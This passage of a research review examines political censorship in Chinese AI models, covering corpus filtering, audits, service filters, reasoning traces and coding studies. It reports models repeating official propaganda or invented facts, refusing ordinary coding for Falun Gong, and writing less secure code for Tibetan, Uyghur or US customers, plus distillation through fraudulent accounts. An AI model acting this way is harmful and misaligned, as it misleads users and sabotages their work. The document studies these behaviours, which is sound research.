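Neither has to be thorough for a provider to pass. The inspection by hand covers at least 4,000 items. If one document in 100,000 describes the Tiananmen crackdown, a sample of that size has a 96% chance of containing none of them, even if the provider removed none. The software check covers at least a tenth of the corpus, but it uses keywords and classifiers much like those used for the filtering, so it would tend to miss the same documents. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

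Developers' accounts give few signs of political filtering, though they are not very informative. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek removed batches of automatically generated and templated web pages, to avoid the degradation that can follow when models train on machine-written text. DeepSeek also enlarged the multilingual part of its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. The paper doesn't mention a political filter, but DeepSeek built on the data for DeepSeek-V3 and largely kept its pre-processing without describing it again, so the new corpus could have inherited one. A company also has little to gain from telling foreign users about such a filter.

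The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about the training data for Index-1.9B, a small Chinese model. The developers cleaned most of the 2.8 trillion tokens with simple rules and used classifiers sparingly, to keep the classifiers' biases out of the corpus. English text outweighed Chinese by five to four, so the corpus had roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of English, which could include many foreign accounts of Chinese politics. However, the developers also raised the share of books, encyclopaedias and academic papers towards the end of pretraining. If the Chinese ones came from mainland publishers, the last material on recent history that the model was pretrained on would have been closer to the official account.

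Scrubbing the training data also has a practical limit. In the Hacker News discussion of s314's post, one reader suggested using AI to replace problematic passages with the party line. Another answered that this might work for single events but would be very hard for subjects closely connected to facts that the developer wants the model to know. A useful assistant has to know which currency people use in Taiwan, whose laws apply there and what a traveller needs to enter. A model that learns these facts has most of what it needs to infer that Beijing does not govern the island.

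Training the model to give acceptable answers avoids that difficulty, and DeepSeek seems to have put some effort into this. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract training material from its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges. In some of them, Claude wrote "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic did not report the same of Moonshot or MiniMax.

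Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata. It infers that DeepSeek "likely" wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the same statement to argue for export controls, and it did not say how many of the exchanges were political. If its inference is right, DeepSeek was producing examples for its models to imitate, which suggests that it did not expect filtering the corpus to be enough. But such examples would have been of some use even with a filtered corpus, because users can bring up forbidden facts themselves.

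### For which models and topics the assumption holds

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether the restrictions in DeepSeek's models come from the training corpus, fine-tuning or later filtering. A comparison in *R1dacted* (2025) helps narrow this down. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its general chat model V3, so the two share their pretraining. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, which censored only 1,344 (13.4%). If gaps in the pretraining text had caused R1's censorship, V3 should have censored these prompts about as often.

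The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had failed on, without regard to whether V3 failed on them too. It also shows only that V3 answered, not that its answers were correct, and V3 might have been making things up about events that weren't in its training data. Even so, most of R1's extra censorship on these prompts must have come from something other than the shared pretraining.

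s314's plain-text test is the main evidence that Qwen had learned the facts before post-training. The chat models' answers give some support. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. If a correct answer includes details that nobody could guess, the model must have learned them in training, and probably not in post-training meant to suppress the subject. For other Chinese developers, the case rests more on analogy with Qwen, as they work under the same rules and train on much of the same web text.

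What a model learned before post-training probably depends more on the topic than on the developer, because foreign coverage varies so much from one event to another. It is safest to assume that the models learned the facts of the 1989 crackdown and the persecution of Falun Gong. It is also safe to assume that they learned basic facts about Xi and the political system, but the base model's stance on those topics depends on the format of the prompt, so there is no single earlier stance that a researcher could look for after post-training.

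The assumption is weakest for little-known local protests, which s314's test doesn't cover because all its examples are famous abroad. If a chat model can't describe a strike in a provincial factory, researchers should ask the base model, in plain text and in Chinese, before they treat the failure as a sign that post-training overrode what the model had learned.

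## Audits of the answers that released models give

A chat model may not describe the 1989 crackdown even if it learned about the event in pretraining. To measure how often chat models do describe it, researchers audit them by asking each one a fixed set of questions, usually many times, and classifying the answers. These audits measure a model's default answer. They can also reveal something about the facts and the stance in that answer, although many audits combine the two in one score.

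### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked that whole edition in 2015. They tested four Chinese and five American models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the others in 2023. They held 100 conversations with nearly every model, asking all the questions in random order each time.

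| Model | Refused, in Chinese | Completely inaccurate, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | about 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short answers. This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time, but it would count a long response that repeated the government's position as an answer rather than a refusal. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even with refusals excluded.

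An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. BaiChuan's two figures show that refusals did not count as inaccurate. If the inaccuracy figures are shares of all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about 34% of DeepSeek's. The models that refused most would then look considerably less accurate than the table suggests.

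Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question. For example, one Chinese model replied that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Others omitted the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall. Some contained made-up facts, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

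An invention like that is hard to interpret, because the model might never have learned who Liu was, or post-training might have made the true answer unlikely. If the same model identified Liu correctly in even a few of the other repeated conversations, it had retained the fact. Pan and Xu have published their data, so someone could check this.

### Could gaps in the training text explain the results?

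Pan and Xu argue that gaps in Chinese-language text don't fully explain the censorship, because if they did, the models would censor mainly when the question is in Chinese. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The argument is fairly good because English text covers many of these events well, but it holds only if the Chinese developers trained on enough of that text.

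The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, which covered subjects such as regulations and top leaders, and the answers were about equally long. This suggests that weaker technology or different customers did not cause the gap. It is weaker evidence against missing training text as the cause, because Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about it, so the Chinese web also covers these topics.

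Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's low refusal rate may reflect its academic origins as well as its release before the 2023 rules. Their study is observational, so training data and engineering choices may also explain part of the gap.

A filter on the developer's side may also account for some of the refusals, because Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, where such a filter can return a stock apology. In one of their examples, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Either a crude filter or an overgeneralized refusal in the model's weights could produce that answer.

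*R1dacted* compares two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, that share their pretraining, so differences in pretraining text can't explain why V3 censored far less. The comparison was biased because it used only prompts that R1 had censored, but the researchers also tested R1 on questions that weren't chosen that way. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86 of them. Its lowest rate, on the Great Leap Forward, was 67%. Since R1 censored most of these questions too, the bias in the original sample can explain only a small part of the gap between the two models.

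The gap between R1 and V3 shows how far post-training can move the default answer, but not whether R1 lost the facts or only stopped giving them. V3 was also post-trained, so its answers don't reliably show what the base model knew. The researchers ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, where the host's settings may have affected some answers.

### From refusal to official framing

Of R1's censored answers to the 10,030 prompts, only 2.7% were refusals. The other 97.3% were template-like replies that were positive about China, so counting only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship. For example, when asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 answered that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and said almost nothing about the movement.

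In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) looked for a similar pattern across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, using 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese on eight topics. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts). The averages exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average framing score |
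|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank reads this as a move from refusal to official framing, and treats it as a suggestive trend rather than a law. Even that may be too strong, because refusals rose before they fell and the numbers are tiny. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B had the same underlying refusal rate, chance alone would put all four refusals in the older model about 5% of the time. Gemini also judged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short censorship scripts, to be close to refusals. The framing score started at 4.33 out of 5, so it had little room to rise. It is safer to conclude that official framing was already the main form of control in Qwen2.5 and remained so.

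The scores also depend on Gemini, which is an unreliable judge. In a related test, Frank compared how a person and three AI models, including Gemini, sorted 96 answers into eight categories. The answers came from models whose internals Frank had altered. Gemini chose the same category as the person for 54% of the answers, and agreement rose to 87.5% when the categories were merged into three. Gemini labelled 43 answers as evading the question in the party's favour, but the person agreed on only 14 and judged about half of the others to be partly factual. Gemini may therefore have given vague answers higher framing scores than they deserved.

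Firmer support comes from human readers, who classified 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They found none in the answers of Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, and rated 88% of them accurate. A second reader's propaganda labels agreed well with the first's (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's high score for Qwen2.5-7B, at least, was not just an error.

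Audits of newer and larger models also find much official framing. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, using 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), Aleph Alpha's automatic classifier rated 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, deflected the question or refused. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% and Mistral Small 92%, so an unbalanced rating is not necessarily a sign of state alignment. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad.

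*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a larger variety of tests by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Vals put hundreds of free-response questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages, and scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. The exception was DeepSeek's latest model, which often refused questions on political topics. Aleph Alpha also found a high refusal rate, about two thirds, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

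DeepSeek seems to have moved from official framing in R1 to frequent refusals, the reverse of Qwen's change. If the testers used DeepSeek's own service, a filter may have produced some of these refusals. But if the weights produced them, developers have made different choices at different times, and there is no general trend from refusal to official framing.

The Chinese models in the Vals AI test also varied widely in stance. Asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented it extensively. Yet an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4.7, was consistently unable to answer sensitive questions when Lingua Sinica tried it. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested a GLM model hosted by the French company Mistral and got propaganda or refusals in 64% of its Chinese answers and 47% of its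 English ones. These tests used different questions, versions and hosts, but the results differ so much that an audit of one model is weak evidence of how the developer's next one will answer.

In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, according to anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. That is well above the 60% Pan and Xu found for BaiChuan, but they counted refusals, while Interpretic counted answers judged to be censored. Interpretic did not name the judging model, and it benefits from a high figure because it publishes a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed.

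### Where the official line stops

Audits can also look for the sharp edge around trained topics that masking predicts, or the gradual fading that strengthening predicts.

Frank tested for an edge by pairing 32 questions about China with questions of the same form about other countries. For example, Frank matched Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. All nine open-weight models that Frank examined scored about 1, or neutral, on the questions about other countries. That looks like a sharp edge, but a model with a strengthened official voice could also be neutral about Kent State, because Beijing has no particular line on it to repeat.

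CEIAS found that the official line extended to questions about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Aleph Alpha reports a similar case in which Qwen 3.6, asked about censorship in the United States, began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's way of managing the internet.

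These results fit strengthening better than a mask tied to particular events. But a broader mask, triggered by a subject such as human rights rather than by China itself, could also produce them. CEIAS concludes that the topic matters more than the country. Separating the two explanations would require questions that move steadily further from the trained subjects, to see whether official framing stops abruptly or fades out.

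They would also need enough questions. Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers, 38 of which gave usable results, and measured how much more often each model censored the questions about China than the parallel ones. The first version used eight questions of each kind, so a single answer could change the result by 12.5 percentage points. With 32 of each kind, many of the apparent effects vanished:

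| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

Frank attributes these swings to small samples, which is plausible for the first three models but not for ERNIE. If ERNIE's true gap were 74 points, a result of −50 on eight questions would be about five standard errors too low. Something else must have changed between the two versions, perhaps the way the hosting platform served the model.

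In the larger version, only four models had a gap of more than 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and, surprisingly, Amazon's Nova. Another 29 had gaps within ten points of zero, including several Chinese models and all the leading Western models that Frank tested. If the screen mainly detected refusals, a model with a small gap could still give answers that use official framing. It is unclear what the screen detected, because Qwen3-8B had a gap of 74 points but refused only 12.5% of the English questions when Frank tested it separately.

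### Same model, different answers

Audits give the best evidence about how deep post-training goes when the same model answers differently in different contexts. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its post-training had clearly not overridden those facts, and the use of Chinese was part of what triggered the refusals.

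R1's censorship also varied with language, though less sharply. *R1dacted* reports that R1 censored 99.6% of the paper's prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The paper used prompts that R1 had censored in English, so some decline was likely in any other language, but the result in Chinese suggests that this effect is small. The drop in Farsi fits a mask that developers trained mostly in Chinese and English. It could also mean that R1 had learned from less official text in Farsi, or that GPT-4.1, which classified the answers, was worse at recognizing censorship in Farsi.

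Vals AI also varied the context in which models worked. Telling Chinese models that a company in the United States was using them generally made their answers less favourable to China. Running them inside software for coding agents generally had the same effect, and usually made them refuse less often too. The first result is weak evidence of what stance survived post-training, because mentioning an American company hints at the answer the user would like. The coding software doesn't obviously carry such a hint, so it is better evidence that the official stance depends on the chat setting. However, Ozerov reports that requiring yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially, and that models then reasoned much more often about which response was expected in the test.

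A model that gives the official answer in every language and setting tested may have lost the facts, may never have learned them, or may state them only in a context the auditor didn't try. Repeating the questions makes the estimate of the default answer more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

### Same answer, different causes

Some models developed outside China also give the Chinese government's official answers. In Mendès France's tests, the French model Mistral Medium denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese. It never denied this in ten answers in French and English, and American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral had no obvious reason to train its models to do this, so they may have learned it from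 Chinese web text or from text written by Chinese models.

Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha suspects the cause is text from DeepSeek and Qwen models, which supplied about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in its post-training data. Jarvis AI points out that this explanation is an interpretation and has not been proven. If it is right, censored text that makes up less than 0.04% of the post-training data can noticeably change a model's answers.

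Models can also treat governments differently without a political instruction to do so. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports that chatbots criticize Western leaders more than autocrats. One possible reason is that models have more criticism of Western leaders to learn from, because a free press publishes it.

Audits of other governments' models would help to separate the effects of state pressure from those of Chinese text, but there is little evidence from outside China. Russia may be the best place to start. Its largest bank, Sber, published the weights of GigaChat 4 in November 2026, according to Stief's *Open-Weight-Modelle auf dem Prüfstand* (2026). Researchers can therefore run the model themselves, without a service filter, and ask it matched questions about Russian politics.

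## Leaks of suppressed content and effects on unrelated tasks

Audits record what a model tells users who ask it directly. Evidence about how deep post-training goes can also come from text that users weren't meant to see and from tasks unrelated to politics. A restriction looks shallow if the model writes out a suppressed fact and a filter then deletes it, but if political training also makes a model write less secure software, it must have changed more than a few answers.

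### Answers that vanish from the screen

Chat services send an answer to the user's device in small pieces while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks the output may block an answer after much of it has arrived. Ablove and colleagues intercepted such traffic. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content. According to their presentation of the study, when they asked about mass surveillance, the service sent links to Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, then several sentences that mentioned arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang, and then an error code for text that had failed inspection.

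These codes help show where the restriction is applied. Qwen's codes distinguish a rejected question from a rejected answer, whereas a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. Output blocks made up 79% of all blocks on Baidu-Chat and 62% on DeepSeek. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average almost as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two.

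A leak of this kind shows that the model wrote the text, so the restriction was in the service filter and not in the weights. An audit of an app can therefore mislead about what post-training did to the model. If a model wrote a factual answer 80% of the time and the filter removed 90% of those answers, users would see a factual answer only 8% of the time.

Of the 349 queries whose output was blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five runs. The model words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. Blocking was more consistent when almost any accurate answer would contain a sensitive term, such as Xi's name.

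A model can write suppressed facts without having retained them if it can search the web. Ablove and colleagues left web search on, and Baidu-Chat, Kimi and Qwen completed a search for more than 80% of the questions they didn't block at the start, so they may have been summarising pages they had just retrieved. DeepSeek searched for only about 15% of such questions. The published rates imply that DeepSeek wrote about half of its blocked answers without a search, which is better evidence that it had retained the facts, though some were as basic as the name of China's leader.

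DeepSeek was still displaying answers and then removing them in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November in which the lab asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning as it found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them. It wrote that the internet regulator's clean-up campaigns target the promotion of "extreme feminism". The lab saved this text and confirmed that the information about the campaigns was accurate. When the researchers looked again, a single line had replaced all the text: "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

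Ablove and colleagues had recorded almost the same sentence among the messages that services show when they block a query, so a filter is the likely cause. But only reasoning and search notes vanished, not a finished answer, and the facts came from the web. The case shows that DeepSeek's model would collect and summarise critical material, but it provides little evidence of what the model had retained from pretraining.

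The same model could also give different answers to the same question. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in simplified Chinese, why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post. One answer called it a normal rotation of officials, while the other four cited reports of an extramarital affair. Post-training had apparently led Qwen to give the official version sometimes but not usually, though the search results may have influenced the answers.

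### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a chain of thought before they answer. Anything in the reasoning that the answer leaves out might show what the model would have said without its political training. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for such omissions using 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives censored Chinese articles. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

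For 12 topics, R1 returned neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these requests produced an error message about risky content, which suggests that the API has a filter.

In another 72 cases, about 11%, R1's reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but its answer contained none. In these cases, R1 changed the subject between its reasoning and its answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with 20 comparison topics such as global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the keywords came from the prompt, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the reasoning was about the question, not that R1 had retained anything about the topic.

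The researchers also tried to find out what R1 had left out of its answers. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about particular events, V3 used "transparency" in 52 cases where R1 didn't, and "fact" in 58. On broader topics, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. The researchers interpret these differences as suppression of language about accountability, with some propaganda in its place.

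That is a lot to infer from a comparison between two different models. V3 has its own post-training, and it may not have treated the reasoning as a question to answer. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion", which are words one might use to review an essay. V3 may sometimes have been reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing and added these words itself, in which case R1 didn't drop them.

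A cleaner example comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which ran R1's published weights without DeepSeek's app or API. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Before each one-sentence refusal, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. The reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and included a decision to concentrate on the technical side. The refusals must have come from the weights, because no service filter was involved.

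This looks like a mask that takes effect when the model switches from reasoning to answering. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a shallow adjustment best reproduces the first few words of a chat model's answer. However, R1 was refusing to help with ordinary programming, which it does for other customers. The example therefore shows that post-training can stop an answer at a late stage, but not whether R1 had kept the facts about Falun Gong.

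*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025), a study that includes smaller models trained on R1's outputs, found that some models skip the reasoning step on sensitive questions. Missing reasoning could mean that the model has nothing to say, or that training taught it to go straight to a stock reply. The reasoning researchers can read is also a biased sample, because it comes from the questions on which the model still reasons.

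If a reasoning trace contains specific, correct details that the prompt and the search results did not supply, the model must have retained them. A trace without such details is much weaker evidence that the model lost them, because the reasoning can be state-aligned too. In Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara's study, about a quarter of the prompts on historical issues triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on history stayed close to those V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning and the answer may both have moved away from the question.

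Traces are worse evidence of stance. A model may set out a critic's argument to rebut it, or work out which answer its developer would accept. A trace also may not explain the answer. R1 decided to concentrate on the technical side but then refused, so something other than the stated reasoning determined the outcome. Rules that a model produces about its own behaviour have a similar problem. CEIAS cites a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive" for questions about China, but called for neutrality on the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Those rules describe Qwen3's behaviour fairly well, but the model could have composed them on the spot.

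### Less secure code for sensitive customers

CrowdStrike mainly tested whether political words affect programming. It gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For example, it might tell R1 that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. It tried each of 121 variations five times per task, or 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model scored how vulnerable the code was. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, that model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

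R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. That rate was fairly normal, since Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-weight model. It rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each variation had only 250 answers. If the answers are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But there were 120 variations to compare with the baseline, so we should expect three or four gaps of that size even if the added phrases had no effect. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. That claim is stronger evidence if it combines many variations, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for it.

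The scoring may also be unreliable. The LessWrong user gersonkroiz, using a similar five-point scale, tried several versions of the tasks and the judge's instructions and found none worthwhile. A language model judge might also score the same code differently if its prompt identifies the customer as a Uyghur group, though CrowdStrike's check against a human scorer makes a large error of this kind less likely.

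In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community centre. R1 wrote a working app with no real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every app had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. CrowdStrike says that apps for a football fan club had milder flaws, but doesn't report how often they occurred.

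The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) tested four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. It used CrowdStrike's form of system prompt, with 27 combinations of customer and country. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130%. The trials were spread over five models and also covered other tasks, so each comparison probably rests on few answers.

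Luria's own study, for the company Hirundo, measured security more directly. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder write the same web service again and again, with accounts, logins and storage for private text. Only the customer changed. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security benchmark, so the result didn't depend on a language model's opinion. It repeated the test after altering the weights to remove the model's pro-government answers. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the main figures:

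| Customers compared | Flaw | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | App can be hacked | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | Any user can read others' secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defence contractor and neutral customer, both with an instruction to write secure code | App can be hacked | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

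Hirundo built 190 apps for each political customer and 380 for the neutral one, but only 70 per prompt for the comparison with a security instruction. At these sample sizes, each gap in the original model is a little over two standard errors. The three comparisons also differ in their customer pairs, flaws or instructions. Four customers and two flaws allow twelve comparisons even without the security instruction, so it matters how Hirundo chose these three. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) adds that the task had the clearest gap of the 11 in a trial, and that Hirundo picked the US and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. The effect may be real for this task but absent from most programming.

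All three companies have an interest in the result. CrowdStrike sells security products, including some for AI. Booz Allen works for the US government, and Hirundo offers "Westernized" versions of Chinese models. Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. The anoni.net community, which wrote *Measurements*, had found no outside replication by 1 November 2026.

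### Official language in answers about other countries

The evidence for spillover is stronger when the task is to answer a question. CEIAS asked one model each from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, in English and then in Mandarin. CEIAS had Claude score how far each answer shifted from the country in the question to China. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Moonshot's Kimi gave one sentence about Australia and then turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development.

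Claude scored 551 answers as substantially taken over by China, and about 68% of those as completely taken over. Questions about food, geography or education mostly got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Alibaba's Qwen began its answer with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

The spread is therefore wide but has limits. It reaches human rights in Estonia but not Estonian cooking. Language also matters a great deal for some of the models. These are the shares of substantially displaced answers on the ten most sensitive topics:

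| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to third-party hosts. The hosts' settings could exaggerate the differences between models, but they probably don't explain praise for the Communist Party in an answer about Australia.

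### Would a thin mask spill over?

A thin mask would only replace the answers to forbidden questions. If a request for payment software mentioned Tibet, the mask should either do nothing or produce a refusal, and there is no obvious reason for the software to get worse. Worse code would therefore suggest that post-training had changed how the model treats Tibetans more generally. CrowdStrike tentatively proposes a change of this kind. It doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that pro-government training taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, which then led to bad behaviour in an unrelated task. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

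The inference fails if the association existed before post-training. If pretraining pages that mention Tibet or Hong Kong activists also tend to discuss hacking or contain amateurish code, then mentioning either one could make insecure code slightly more likely without any political training. CrowdStrike's list of customers included organisations run by the Islamic State. The result for those organisations would help test whether any notorious name has this effect, but CrowdStrike doesn't report it.

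CrowdStrike found that the bias was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. This counts against a simple version of the pretraining explanation, because DeepSeek's pretraining text can't have affected that model directly. However, R1's answers could have passed on an association R1 had learned in pretraining, and Llama could have had one of its own.

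Hirundo offers its altered model as proof that political training caused the gaps. The gaps closed even though, Hirundo says, it used no programming tasks or customer descriptions to make the change. But the change also improved apps for neutral customers. The share that leaked secrets fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction the share open to hacking fell from 59% to 48%, so Hirundo had evidently altered more than the model's politics. *Measurements* reports that another comparison still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the effect shifted from the country to the type of organisation, but an ordinary association between defence work and hacking could produce the same result.

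Even fairly shallow suppression could have side effects. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally wrote more secure code than other models of the same size. If a sensitive word makes R1 cut its reasoning short, as happens in the models that skip reasoning, R1 could write less secure code without any hostility towards the customer. Researchers could check this by comparing the length of R1's reasoning for sensitive and neutral customers. Shorter reasoning wouldn't explain the results for Qwen3-Coder, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

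Pretraining is a less convincing explanation for the CEIAS results. The four developers presumably used much of the same Chinese web text, yet the rates in Mandarin ranged from about 14% for Qwen to 83% for Kimi. Differences in post-training are the most likely reason, unless the hosts were responsible. The phrases could still have come from official Chinese writing about human rights, with each developer's post-training making them more or less likely. Such strengthening would explain the higher rates in Mandarin, though a mask triggered by whole subjects is also possible.

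The most direct test for code would be to give a base model and its chat version the same tasks for the same customers. If the base model's code also got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet, only the additional decline in the chat model would be evidence against the view that post-training is a thin mask. DeepSeek-V3 shares R1's pretraining and censors far less, so comparing the two would be an easier but less direct test. If V3 wrote equally secure code for every customer, R1's later training would be the likely cause of the gap in R1's code.

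## Experiments that try to draw out truthful answers

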